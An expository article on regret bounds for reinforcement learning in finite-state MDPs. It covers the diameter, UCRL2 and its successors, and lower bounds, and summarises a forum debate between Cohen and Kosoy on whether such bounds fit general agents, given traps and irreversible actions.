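# Regret bounds for reinforcement learning in finite-state MDPs, and whether they are realistic for a general agent

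## What a regret bound promises, and why its use for general agents is disputed

A regret bound is a mathematical guarantee for an agent that has to learn how its environment works. It limits how much less reward the agent collects, over a stated span of time, than an agent that knew the best course of action from the start. Researchers use such bounds to judge algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. The theory is most developed for environments with finitely many states. Researchers disagree about how well it applies to a general agent, which acts in the open world rather than in a small model of it, mostly because the usual proofs assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

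### States, actions and rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent sees the environment's state and picks an action, then receives a reward as the environment moves to its next state. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier steps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a finite MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, a reward function with values between 0 and 1, and a transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state for each state and action.

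For example, an agent might operate a machine that is either sound or worn. At each step, the agent can run the machine or service it. Running a sound machine earns a reward of 1 and wears it out with probability 0.1. Running a worn machine earns 0.4 and leaves it worn. Servicing the machine earns 0 and makes it sound for the next step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, given the state or the whole history so far. The best policy in the long run is to run the machine while it is sound and service it as soon as it is worn. This earns 1 for ten steps on average, then 0 for one step, or about 0.91 per step. If the agent always runs the machine, its average reward per step falls towards 0.4.

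Anyone who has these numbers can work out the best policy by hand, but a learner does not have them. It cannot know that servicing restores the machine until it has tried servicing, and every trial uses a step on which it might otherwise have earned a reward.

### Regret, and what "sublinear" buys

Regret is the size of that cost. Over T steps, with r₁ to r_T for the rewards and E for the expected value,

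Regret(T) = E[r₁ + … + r_T under the reference policy] − E[r₁ + … + r_T under the learner],

where both start from the same state. The common start matters more than it may seem to. A learner that has spoilt its own situation goes on paying for the damage, because the reference policy never did any. The reference is usually the optimal policy, though it need not be. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees* (2025) compares the agent with a mentor, an outside party from whom the agent can ask for guidance. For agents that never stop learning, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different yardstick altogether, which they call deviation regret.

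In the machine example, an agent that never tries the service action loses about 0.51 per step, or about 5,100 after 10,000 steps, so its regret is linear in T. An agent that runs the worn machine a hundred times before first trying a service, and makes no mistakes afterwards, loses about 51 in total, no matter how much longer it runs. Real learning algorithms mostly fall between the two, because they have to keep checking whether their observations so far were typical.

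Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than T, so that regret per step goes to zero. Kosoy treats this as the formal meaning of "the agent learns the environment". How useful a sublinear bound is in practice also depends on its constant, which affects how long the agent must run before the bound on regret per step becomes small. Suppose a theorem caps regret at 100√T, and the agent acts once a second. After 10,000 steps, or just under three hours, the cap is 10,000, or 1 per step. Since every reward lies between 0 and 1, even an agent that learned nothing would stay under it. After 100 million steps, or a little more than three years, the cap is 0.01 per step, which is a strong guarantee. Reaching 0.001 per step would take a hundred times as long, more than three centuries.

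### Three settings and two standards

Theorists prove regret bounds in three settings, and the main difference between them lies in what becomes of a mistake.

In the episodic setting, the run is divided into episodes of fixed length and the state resets after each one, as in the finite-horizon MDPs that *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes. Damage to the machine in one episode therefore doesn't carry over to the next. Some authors keep the environment unchanged and measure regret differently. As Kosoy explains, they compare the learner in each episode with a policy that copies the learner through all earlier episodes and acts optimally only in the current one. Both start the episode with the same earlier damage, so its effects cancel out in the comparison.

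The second setting has one long run without resets, and regret is measured against the highest average reward per step that any policy can reach. The agent must continue from whatever state its actions lead to, so most results assume a communicating MDP, in which every state can be reached from every other under some policy. *Regret bounds for learning state representations in reinforcement learning* presents an algorithm whose regret over T steps in any communicating MDP is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was of order T^(2/3). At 100 million steps, √T is 10,000 and T^(2/3) is about 215,000.

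The assumption that the MDP is communicating rules out traps. A trap is a state where the agent, once it enters, loses a fixed share of its long-run value whatever it does next. The two-state machine has no traps, but it would have one if running a worn machine sometimes led to a third state, wrecked, where every later reward is 0 and no action leads back. Kosoy shows that when traps are possible, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret without some further assumption.

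In the third setting there is again a single run, but later rewards count for less. The agent multiplies a reward n steps away by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, and so plans about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead: 100 steps when γ is 0.99, and 10,000 when it is 0.9999. Kosoy defines the agent's utility as

(1−γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

and the factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. With γ fixed, early losses keep their weight and no later good conduct makes up for them. The theorems therefore concern what happens as γ approaches 1, that is, whether regret shrinks to nothing for more and more patient agents. The planning horizon 1/(1−γ) plays the part that T plays elsewhere. A loss of order √T over T steps corresponds to a discounted regret, on Kosoy's scale, of order √(1−γ).

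In any of these settings, a regret bound can be worst-case or Bayesian. A worst-case bound holds for every environment in a stated class. A Bayesian bound limits the average regret over a prior, which is the set of probabilities the agent gives to the possible environments before it starts. Suppose the prior gives 99% to one kind of machine, on which the learner's regret is 10, and 1% to another, on which it is 500. The average regret is 14.9 and the worst case is 500. Regret against the optimal policy is never negative, so if the prior gives equal weight to N environments, the regret in any one of them is at most N times the average. Kosoy uses this crude step to turn a Bayesian bound into a worst-case bound N times as large.

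### The exchange over MDPs and general agents

A short exchange on the web forum LessWrong, under the post *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, is about how far this carries over to a general agent. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) The post is apparently by Michael Cohen and the main reply apparently by Vanessa Kosoy, who have both worked on reinforcement learning with a focus on safety.

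Cohen's post starts with planning and does not mention regret. An agent with a model of the world can plan by searching through every sequence of actions and their possible outcomes, which is called expectimax. For the machine above, looking twenty steps ahead means searching about a million sequences of actions. If the agent treats the world as a finite MDP, it can calculate what each state is worth with a given number of steps left, store the result, and reuse it whenever another plan reaches the same point. With two states, two actions and twenty steps, this takes 80 evaluations. Cohen agrees that this is a clear gain but doubts that the MDP approach offers much more. He guesses that if an advanced agent did well, it would be largely because it never examined most plans even once, so it would have little need for a way to avoid examining them twice.

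He adds that when a trained function approximator, such as a neural network, estimates the values, the approach has no upper limit on its power, but only because the approximator may itself contain a clever learning algorithm that does most of the learning. He proposes treating the agent's entire history of interaction as the state instead. He presents all this as a small and very disputable argument against making finite MDPs the default in safety work. When another commenter asked whether he objected to the Markov property, he answered that he would object to the finite number of states, since the world is not a finite-state MDP and a model that treats it as one may discard information.

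In reply, Kosoy gives two reasons for keeping the finite case. First, regret bounds are easier to prove there, which makes it a good warm-up even for someone who means to go further, and some of the algorithms and proof techniques carry over to MDPs with continuous states. Second, an agent might learn which features of its history matter, and so map an unmanageable past onto a manageable set of states. Such a map may not preserve the environment's dynamics exactly, but Kosoy answers that any workable algorithm has to accept approximate models anyway.

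Hutter (2009) had already worked on the second idea in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*. He observed that general agents face long, non-Markovian streams of observations, while the theory was well developed only for small finite MDPs. He described turning such streams into small finite MDPs as an art that took designers much effort, and set out to automate it. The algorithm in *Regret bounds for learning state representations in reinforcement learning* belongs to the same line of work. The agent receives several candidate representations, at least one of which yields an MDP, and has to do well without knowing in advance which one does. Cohen agreed that there had been good progress in this area.

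Cohen maintained that regret bounds are unrealistic for an AGI, except for one that consults an optimal teacher before every action, which he said would be useless. He argued that real-world actions are never recoverable, and that nobody can be sure an agent has chosen optimally when it chooses for itself. The argument depends on the definition of regret, which compares the learner with a reference policy that knows the environment and starts in the same state. If the first action can permanently close off something valuable, a learner that does not yet know which action does so may fall behind the reference policy immediately and never catch up. A teacher who knew the right action could prevent this, but would be needed at every step, so the agent would add nothing to what the teacher could do alone.

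*Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (2024) gives swallowing poison and crashing a robotic vehicle as examples of such actions. It also explains why a reset often doesn't solve the problem. A reset may be too expensive if the agent has destroyed itself, it can't undo irreparable harm to other people, and it may be impossible if the agent is no longer under human supervision.

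Cohen had a related doubt about Kosoy's own results. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) derives a regret bound for one unbroken run in which the agent can hand some of its decisions to an advisor. Cohen commented that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, roughly those in which the agent can always get back to where it was. He had found a line in the proofs that assumes every state is reachable from the initial one, which does not guarantee that the agent can return to the initial state.

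In the exchange over MDPs, Kosoy answered the objection about recoverability in three steps. First, a subjective regret bound, which measures an agent against its own prior, requires only that some actions are approximately recoverable, and Kosoy takes this to be true of the real world. Second, whatever it means to deal rationally with irreversible actions should translate into mathematical conditions. Some of these might still resemble regret bounds, and finite MDPs are the natural place to start looking for them. Third, Kosoy proposed a sanity test, which checks whether a candidate algorithm has low regret when given a prior in which every action is recoverable. Passing does not prove the algorithm fit for the real world, but Kosoy holds that a sound algorithm has to pass. For example, an agent fails if it runs a worn machine forever when trying the service action would take only one step,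 because the prior contains no traps that would justify avoiding the trial.

Kosoy and Cohen also differed over how much an agent can learn about a state without visiting it. Kosoy suspected that Cohen had in mind algorithms with something like a uniform prior over transition kernels, for which the only way to learn about a state is to visit it. With a more structured prior, the agent can use what it sees in one state to learn about others, and it can then learn much faster, provided the environment really does come from that prior. Kosoy's example was a bound by Osband and Van Roy that depends on a dimension of the set of hypotheses. This dimension can be far smaller than the number of states and actions. *Entropic regret I deterministic MDPs* builds on their result and does not need resets, but it assumes that there are no traps, and Cohen's objection applies to that assumption.

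Another commenter called finite MDPs unrealistic but said they had led to the central insights in work on instrumental convergence (the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps) much sooner than a richer model would have.

Much of the dispute depends on what "recoverable" means. In the strict sense, no action is recoverable, because the time step has passed and the serviced machine has one more repair in its history. But regret counts only reward, so in a looser sense an action is recoverable if the agent can return to a position worth nearly as much as the one it left. Kosoy's reply relies on this looser sense. Cohen's point about acting alone does not require the strict sense, because an agent in a world it does not yet know still has to find out which of its actions are recoverable in the looser one.

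## How low regret is proved when states are finite

The standard theory of finite MDPs does not answer Cohen's objection, because it assumes that the agent can get back to any state it has left. Given that assumption, the question is how much regret the agent must incur while learning. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the diameter, a measure of how long getting back takes, and UCRL2, an algorithm with a regret bound that depends on the diameter. Many later algorithms for a single run without resets refine UCRL2, and their proofs follow much the same plan.

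### Diameter and bias span

In a communicating MDP, some policy leads from any state to any other, and the diameter D is the length of the hardest such journey. For each pair of states, take the policy that makes the journey in the fewest steps on average. D is the largest of these averages:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over policies π of E[steps from s to s′ under π].

A finite MDP is communicating exactly when D is finite. For the machine that can be sound or worn, getting from worn to sound takes one step, since servicing always works. Getting from sound to worn takes ten steps on average, because the agent has to run the machine until it wears out. So D is 10. Some earlier regret bounds required an ergodic MDP, in which every policy ends up visiting every state. The machine's MDP isn't ergodic, because an agent that services the machine at every step never sees it worn.

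In a communicating MDP, the highest long-run average reward, ρ*, is the same from every state. Jaksch and colleagues therefore define regret as Tρ* minus the rewards the learner collects. The highest expected total reward over T steps differs from Tρ* by at most a constant of order D, so comparing the learner with an optimal policy from the same start would give nearly the same regret.

Two states with the same long-run average can still differ in value, because one of them may give the agent a head start. The optimal bias h measures this. It satisfies, for every state s,

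h(s) + ρ* = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a)·h(s′) ],

where r(s,a) is the mean reward and p(s′|s,a) the probability of moving to s′. The bias span is the largest value of h minus the smallest. With a worn machine the best action is to service it, which earns 0 and makes the machine sound, so h(worn) + ρ* = h(sound). The span is therefore ρ*, or about 0.91. Over its whole future, an agent that starts with a worn machine loses about one step's reward compared with an agent that starts with a sound one.

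The span is so much smaller than the diameter here because D counts the ten steps it takes to wear the machine out, which no sensible agent would choose to do. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) proved that the span never exceeds D when rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent in a poor state can move to a better one and act optimally from there. It gives up at most ρ* per step on the way, so the two states differ in bias by at most ρ* times the number of steps. The argument needs only the time to reach the state with the highest bias, called the one-way diameter, which is 1 for the machine.

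### How UCRL2 chooses its actions

UCRL2 starts with the number of states S, the number of actions A and a number δ, the probability of failure that the designer will accept. It does not need D. The algorithm divides the run into phases and keeps one policy throughout each phase. (Jaksch and colleagues call the phases episodes, but nothing resets between them.)

When a phase starts at step t, the algorithm looks up how often the agent has taken each action in each state. If the agent has tried a state-action pair (s,a) N times, the average of the N rewards estimates the mean reward, and the share of trials that led to each next state estimates the probability of that transition.

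UCRL2 then puts a margin of error around each estimate. A mean reward counts as plausible if it lies within

√( 7·log(2SAt/δ) / (2N) )

of the observed average. A set of transition probabilities counts as plausible if its absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

√( 14·S·log(2At/δ) / N ).

For pairs that the agent has never tried, N is 1. These margins are wide. Suppose the agent has tried a pair 100 times by step 1,000, in an MDP with two states and two actions, and δ is 0.05. The margin is then 0.65 for the reward and 1.78 for the transitions. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so 100 trials rule out very little about the transitions.

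An MDP is plausible if all its rewards and transition probabilities are plausible. UCRL2 picks the plausible MDP with the highest attainable average reward, to within 1/√t, and a policy that is nearly optimal for it. It can search the infinitely many plausible MDPs by treating the choice of transition probabilities as part of the choice of action. It computes the best total reward for one step, then for two steps, and so on, each time giving every action the most favourable plausible reward and transition probabilities. To find those probabilities, it adds half of the margin to the probability of the most valuable next state and takes the same amount away from the least valuable ones. Each round takes about S²A operations.

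This way of planning is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. Before the agent has serviced the machine, servicing could plausibly earn a reward of 1 and leave the machine sound, so an optimistic planner will try it. The agent then either earns the reward that the favourable model predicts or gets evidence that the model is wrong.

The phase ends when the agent has taken some action in some state as often during the phase as in all earlier phases together, which doubles the count for that pair. Then the algorithm updates its estimates and plans again. A count can't double many times, so there are at most SA·log₂(8T/(SA)) phases in T steps. For the machine, that is at most 83 phases in a million steps. Having few phases helps the proof because each change of policy may leave the agent in a bad starting state for the new policy.

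### Why the regret is of order D·S·√(AT)

The proof first deals with the case where the true MDP is outside the plausible set. At step t this happens with probability at most δ/(15t⁶), and Jaksch and colleagues show that, with high probability, the phases where it happens add at most √T to the regret in total.

In every other phase, the true MDP was among the candidates. The planner picked the best candidate, so the average reward it predicts is at least ρ* minus the small planning error of 1/√t. The regret in the phase is therefore at most the amount by which the planner overestimated its policy's average reward. We no longer need to know the optimal policy, and can instead compare the chosen policy's predicted and actual rewards, which can differ only because the model is wrong or the agent is unlucky.

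An error in the estimated reward causes a loss no larger than the error itself. An error in the transition probabilities can cause a larger loss, because it affects predictions of where the agent ends up. If the model overstates the probability of reaching a good state by 0.1, the loss is 0.1 times the difference in value between that state and the one the agent reaches instead. So the proof needs to show that the planner's values differ by at most D between states. From any state, a policy can reach a better one in at most D steps on average and then continue as if it had started there. Each reward is at most 1, so the policy misses at most D in total reward on average, and the value of the first state is at most D lower. This holds in the planner's model because the planner can use any plausible transition probabilities, and the true ones are plausible.

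The cost of one visit now follows. The model's transition probabilities and the true ones both lie within the margin around the observed frequencies, so they differ from each other by at most twice the margin. If the values are shifted so that they run from −D/2 to D/2, which changes nothing else, the cost of a visit to a pair with N earlier visits is at most

2 · √( 14·S·log(2AT/δ) / N ) · D/2 = D · √( 14·S·log(2AT/δ) ) / √N.

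The agent may also be unlucky and land in worse states than the true MDP's transition probabilities suggest. Good and bad luck largely cancel over a long run. By the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, the total loss from bad luck is, with high probability, below D·√(2.5·T·log(8T/δ)) plus at most D for each phase.

The remaining step is to add up 1/√N over all visits. For a pair that the agent visits n times, the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is less than 2√n. UCRL2 updates its counts only between phases, so a count may be as low as half its true value, which raises the constant from 2 to about 2.41. The total over all pairs is largest when the agent spreads its T steps evenly over the SA pairs, and is then of order √(SAT). Multiplying this by D√S, the other factor in the regret bound for each visit, gives D·S·√(AT).

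With the constants and the smaller terms included, the theorem of Jaksch and colleagues reads as follows. With probability at least 1−δ, for every initial state and every T greater than 1,

regret of UCRL2 after T steps ≤ 34 · D · S · √( A·T·log(T/δ) ).

### The bound for an MDP with six states

Take an MDP with S = 6, A = 2 and D = 15, and let δ be 0.05. The factor in front of the root is 34·15·6 = 3,060. The theorem tells us something only once its bound falls below T, the most that any agent can lose. This happens when

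T > 34²·D²·S²·A·log(T/δ) ≈ 18.7 million · log(20T),

that is, after about 430 million steps. At one step per second, this takes more than thirteen years. To guarantee a regret of no more than 0.1 per step takes about 52 billion steps, or roughly 1,600 years.

Six states and two actions give only twelve pairs to learn about, and a person taking notes would hardly need 430 million trials to do it. The figure reflects the proof's worst-case assumptions more than the algorithm's behavior. At every step, the proof assumes that the widest margin of error coincides with the largest possible difference in value. The constant 34 accounts for much of the result because the waiting time grows with its square, which is 1,156. The diameter contributes a factor of 225 and the number of states a factor of 36.

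### Why no algorithm can do much better

Jaksch and colleagues also proved a limit for all algorithms. For any S and A of at least 10, any D of at least 20·log_A(S) and any T of at least DSA, there is an MDP of that size and diameter on which the learner's expected regret is at least

0.015 · √(DSAT).

The six-state example is too small for this theorem, but the reasoning behind the theorem is general. The proof uses a building block with two states, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. Every action leaves the current state with a small probability q = 4/D, so the agent spends about half its time in each. The exception is one slightly better action in the zero-reward state, which leads to the rewarding state with probability q + ε. Jaksch and colleagues join about S/2 copies of this block into one MDP and include the better action in only one of them, so the learner has to find one action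 among roughly SA/4.

To tell a probability of q + ε from one of q, the learner has to try an action about q/ε² times, so testing all the candidates takes on the order of SA·q/ε² steps. An adversary who knows T can make ε just small enough that this testing takes the whole run, which means ε is about √(qSA/T). Until the learner finds the better action, it loses about ε/(4q) per step. Over T steps this adds up to order √(SAT/q), which is order √(DSAT) because q = 4/D.

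The upper and lower bounds thus agree on √T and √A, but UCRL2's bound is larger by a factor of order √(DS), apart from logarithms. The constants widen the gap much further. With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and 10¹² steps, any learner has an expected regret of at least 670,000 in the worst MDP, while UCRL2's guaranteed upper bound, with δ = 0.05, is about 119 billion. Jaksch and colleagues guessed that the lower bound has the right powers of S and D, which left later researchers to look for better algorithms or proofs.

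### How later work closed the gap

Bartlett and Tewari tried to reduce the factor D, which enters the proof only as an upper limit on the range of the planner's values. Their algorithm REGAL favours models in which this range, called the bias span, is small, by maximising the average reward minus a constant C times the span. With the right C, the regret is of order span·S·√(AT), but that C depends on how often the agent will visit each state-action pair in the coming phase, which nobody knows in advance. A second version, REGAL.C, can run without this knowledge, but the designer must supply a number H at least as large as the true span. It ignores all models whose span exceeds H, and its regret is of order H·S·√(AT). For the machine, a designer who knew that H = 1 was safe would replace a factor of 10 with a factor of 1, but it is hard to know this before knowing the MDP. Bartlett and Tewari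 also proposed a third version that doesn't need H, but *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) later reported a major flaw in its proof.

In the REGAL paper, Bartlett and Tewari also argued that regret must sometimes be of order d·√(SAT), where d is the one-way diameter. If so, no algorithm could achieve a bound with √d in place of d. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* shows that the standard techniques do not complete their proof, and suggests that the proof counts some losses twice. A bad choice can lose as much as d in reward because it may lead to d poor steps in a row. The proof sketch counts this full loss at every step until the learner finds the right action, although many of those steps are already included in the loss from an earlier choice. The note conjectures instead that the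 true rate is √(DSAT).

*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) reached that rate with an algorithm called EBF, which uses the information about the bias in an agent's past trajectories. When an agent acts optimally, the rewards on its way from s to s′, minus ρ* for each step, have an expected total of h(s) − h(s′). For instance, servicing the worn machine takes one step and earns 0, and 0 − 0.91 is the difference in bias between worn and sound. UCRL2 ignores the order in which the agent visited its states, so it doesn't use this information. EBF uses it to narrow down h. It then needs to guard mainly against errors in the transition probabilities that matter for a nearly known h, rather than against all errors in them, which removes a factor of √S from the regret bound. The regret is of order √(HSAT), where H is again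 a known upper limit on the span. If the theorem is right, it also refutes the larger lower bound claimed for REGAL, since the span never exceeds the one-way diameter.

EBF needs H as an input, and it has to solve optimisation problems for which nobody has an efficient method. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) claims a regret of order √(DSAT) without either drawback. Its algorithm, UCRL-V, uses the observed variance to set its margins of error, so an outcome never seen in N trials gets a margin of order 1/N instead of 1/√N. UCRL-V also ends its phases earlier than UCRL2 does.

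The status of the UCRL-V result is uncertain. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) compares more than ten earlier algorithms but omits UCRL-V, and it describes EBF as the only one with the optimal rate. Even if the UCRL-V theorem holds, its better rate does not give an earlier guarantee, because the constant in front of the root is 1,024 and there are further logarithms inside the root. In the six-state example, the UCRL-V bound falls below T only after about 190 billion steps, more than 400 times as many as the older UCRL2 bound needs, although the UCRL2 bound has a worse rate.

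Boone and Zhang present their own algorithm, PMEVI-DT, as the first that reaches the optimal rate, runs in polynomial time and needs no prior knowledge of the span. It keeps UCRL2's overall structure and changes the planner. Like EBF, it estimates the bias from past journeys. In each round of planning, it moves the computed values into the region where the true bias is likely to lie. It also limits how much any action can gain from favourable transition probabilities, using the variance of the observed outcomes. In place of a number from the designer, it assumes that the span is at most T^(1/5), which becomes true of any given MDP once T is large enough. For an MDP with a span below c, and T of at least c⁵, the regret is of order

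√( cSAT·log(SAT/δ) ) + c·S^(5/2)·A^(3/2)·T^(9/20)·log²(SAT/δ).

The first term is the optimal rate, up to the logarithm. The second grows more slowly with T, as T^0.45 instead of T^0.5, so it eventually becomes negligible relative to the first. But in the six-state example with c = 15, the second term stays larger until about 10⁴⁹ steps, leaving out the logarithms and assuming equal hidden constants. The result settles how regret scales in the worst case and shows that a computer can achieve this scaling in reasonable time, but it does not provide a useful number for a six-state MDP.

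### Logarithmic regret in a fixed MDP

In the lower bound of order √(DSAT), the difficult MDP can depend on T, and the hidden action's advantage shrinks as T grows. If the MDP stays fixed while T grows, its best policy is better than the rest by a fixed amount, so a learner can eventually be almost certain which policy is best. The learner's regret can then grow as slowly as log T.

Jaksch and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for UCRL2. If g is the difference in average reward between the best policy and the next best, the expected regret is at most

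34²·D²·S²·A·log(T)/g

plus terms that do not grow with T. In the six-state example with g = 0.1, the growing part comes to about 5 billion after 10¹² steps, compared with 24 billion from the bound with √T. When g is very small the logarithmic bound is useless for a long time, and the bound with √T is the better guide.

*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) gives an algorithm whose expected regret in every communicating MDP M is K(M)·log T, plus terms that grow more slowly than log T. Boone and Maillard had already proved that K(M) is the smallest possible coefficient of log T for any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T in every communicating MDP.

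The constant K(M) measures the least regret an agent must incur to gather enough information to reject every alternative MDP that looks the same under optimal play but has a different best policy. Suppose an agent already runs the machine while it is sound and services it when it is worn, and the rewards are noisy with the averages given earlier. The agent never runs a worn machine, so its experience fits equally well with a world in which doing so earns 0.95 on average instead of 0.4, and the best policy is to run the worn machine forever. To rule out this possibility with growing confidence, the agent has to run the worn machine occasionally, about log T times in all. Each trial adds regret and yields some information.

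Boone's algorithm estimates K(M) from its data and explores accordingly. This is difficult because K(M) can jump when M changes only slightly, so a very good estimate of the MDP may still give a poor estimate of K(M). He smooths the calculation to get around this problem. His theorem concerns the limit of large T and gives no estimate of how large T must be for the limit to be a good description.

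### States that the agent can never reach

All the bounds in terms of D require a finite diameter, and designers can easily violate this requirement by accident. They usually list states by combining the values of a few variables, and some combinations may be unreachable. Fruit and colleagues give two examples from standard test problems. In the video game Breakout, a wall of bricks with a hole in the middle is a possible picture, but play that begins with a full wall never produces it. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, the usual state space combines every position with every speed. But the car can't be at the left edge and moving right, because it would have had to gather that speed beyond the edge.

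One such state makes D infinite and UCRL2's bound vacuous. The algorithm's regret can also grow linearly. With no data about the state, UCRL2 assumes that the state offers the highest possible reward and that every action might lead there with some small probability, so it keeps trying to get there. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledged this and sketched a remedy, which is to assume that transitions the agent has never observed have probability 0 and to add some extra exploration between phases. This adds a large constant to the regret. REGAL.C avoids the problem by excluding models with a span above H, which include those where the agent can hardly reach a state of great value.

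Fruit and colleagues' own algorithm, TUCRL, needs neither H nor a list of the reachable states. It assumes that the agent starts in a communicating part of the MDP. Its regret is then of order

D_C · √( Γ·S_C·A·T ),

apart from logarithms, where D_C and S_C are the diameter and the number of states of that part, and Γ is the largest number of states that can follow a single action. Γ is at most S_C, so this is no worse than UCRL2's rate would be if someone had removed the impossible states beforehand.

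Fruit and colleagues prove that when some states may be unreachable, no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without first going through a phase of linear regret whose length is exponential in the parameters of the MDP. A learner can't prove that a state is unreachable by failing to reach it, because the state may be very hard to reach and very rewarding. Boone's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that every state is reachable. An agent whose list of states may include unreachable ones can still have regret of order √T, but in practice it can't achieve logarithmic regret.

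Unreachable states are a milder problem than traps. An agent can waste steps looking for a state it can't enter, but it ends up no worse placed than before, and the optimal policy can't enter the state either. An agent that enters a trap can't get out, while the optimal policy avoids the trap and keeps collecting reward. TUCRL requires that the agent can return to its initial state from every state it can reach, which rules out traps.

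But an infinite diameter does not always signal danger. Bartlett and Tewari describe a two-state MDP in which the agent can move from the first state to the second but never back. Suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step in the first state and 1 in the second, and each attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.01. The diameter is infinite, but the bias span is only 10, and the irreversible move does no harm. If the agent earned 0 in the second state instead, that state would be a trap because the agent could not leave.

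### Where the proof relies on repair

The proof uses the assumption that mistakes can be repaired mainly to limit the planner's values to a range of D. Without that limit, the regret from an error in the model can grow with the time that remains. For the machine as first described, an error of 0.01 in a transition probability adds at most 0.01·10, or 0.1, to the regret per visit, however long the run. If running a worn machine can wreck it for good, however, then with a million steps to go, a sound machine is worth about 910,000 and a wrecked one nothing. An error of 0.01 in the probability of wrecking it can then add up to 9,100. If D is replaced with T in the theorem, the bound always exceeds T, so it guarantees nothing.

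The proof also assumes that repair is possible when it measures regret against the same number ρ* in every state. Bartlett and Tewari exclude general MDPs for this reason, since the agent may end up in a state from which it cannot reach the rewarding ones. Once the machine is wrecked, no policy can earn 0.91 per step, but regret is still measured against that rate, so it grows by 0.91 at every step. The proof also adds at most D to the regret bound for each new phase, which assumes that an agent in a bad position can soon leave it.

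UCRL2 cannot detect that the assumption has failed. Its margin of error for the transition probabilities shrinks as the agent gathers data but never reaches zero. However long the agent has been stuck with a wrecked machine, the margin still allows for some action having a small chance of repairing it, so UCRL2 plans as if the agent could leave the wrecked state, though only after a long time.

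## Why infinite state spaces are harder

The regret bounds for UCRL2 and its successors grow with S, the number of states. The proofs rely on the agent revisiting the same states often enough for its estimates of rewards and transitions to become accurate. In the open world, a designer can rarely list a small set of states that captures everything relevant to what happens next.

Any environment becomes an MDP if the agent's whole history counts as the state, as Cohen proposed in the forum exchange, because the state then includes everything in the past that could affect the next observation. But histories only get longer, so the agent never sees the same one twice. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about 1.1 trillion histories after twenty steps. An agent running UCRL2 would enter each state with no data about any action there, so its margins of error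 would never shrink. The diameter would also be infinite, since no action leads back to a shorter history.

### Forty features are already too many

The trouble starts long before the number of states is infinite. Suppose a household robot describes its surroundings with 40 yes-or-no features, such as whether a door is open or a stove is on. That makes 2⁴⁰ states, again about 1.1 trillion. Let the robot have ten actions, and let the diameter be 250, just above the smallest value that the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues allows here. By that bound, every learner has an expected regret per step of at least

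0.015 · √( DSA/T )

in some MDP of this size, once T is at least DSA. For this to fall to 0.01, T must be 2.25·DSA, or about 6×10¹⁵ steps. At one step per second, this takes nearly 200 million years. UCRL2's own guarantee (with δ = 0.05) reaches 0.01 per step only after about 8×10³⁸ steps. Each further feature doubles the number of states and so doubles the wait in the lower bound.

No algorithm can beat the lower bound, but the bound comes from an unusual MDP. A single slightly better action is hidden among trillions of state-action pairs, and learning about one pair gives the agent no information about any other. In a household, what happens when the robot turns on the stove hardly depends on whether the bedroom door is open, so what it learns with the door open mostly applies with the door closed. To get a useful bound, theorists have to assume some regularity of this kind, and their results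 differ mainly in which regularity they assume and what its drawbacks are.

### Hidden states and the cost of planning

An agent often can't see all the features that matter, which makes planning harder even if it knows exactly how the environment works. Suppose the agent can't tell whether its machine is sound or worn because single rewards are too noisy to show it. It can still calculate the probability that the machine is worn from the time since its last service and the rewards since then. This probability, called the agent's belief, contains all the information in the history that helps predict the future. The problem is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and there are infinitely many because a belief can be any number between 0 and 1.

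Kosoy used this construction to answer Cohen's informal conjecture that MDPs with continuous states are not much more powerful than finite ones, as long as the state space is bounded and closed and the transitions change smoothly from state to state. Kosoy replied that continuous MDPs describe many environments that a finite MDP can only approximate, and that they can be much harder to solve. Finding the best policy when states are hidden is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with moderate memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists believe there is none. For a finite MDP with visible states, the time needed to find the best policy grows only as a power of the number of states.

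### Assuming that similar states behave alike

In *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ortner and Ryabko (2013) treat each state as a point in an n-dimensional cube. For the machine, n could be 1, with the state being its degree of wear between 0 and 1. They assume there is a fixed number L such that, for any action and any two states a distance x apart, the mean rewards differ by at most Lx and the transition probabilities differ by at most Lx in total. Their theorem also covers weaker kinds of smoothness, with worse regret rates.

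Their algorithm, UCCRL, cuts each axis into m equal parts, which gives mⁿ cells. It pools the data from each cell and then proceeds much as UCRL2 does. Treating a whole cell as one state causes a regret of order H·L·T/m, where H is an upper limit on the bias span. Learning about the cells causes a regret of order H·mⁿ·√(AT). Larger cells reduce the second loss and increase the first. The two balance when m is about T^(1/(2n+2)), and the total regret is then of order

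T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out H, L, A and logarithms. In one dimension this is T^(3/4).

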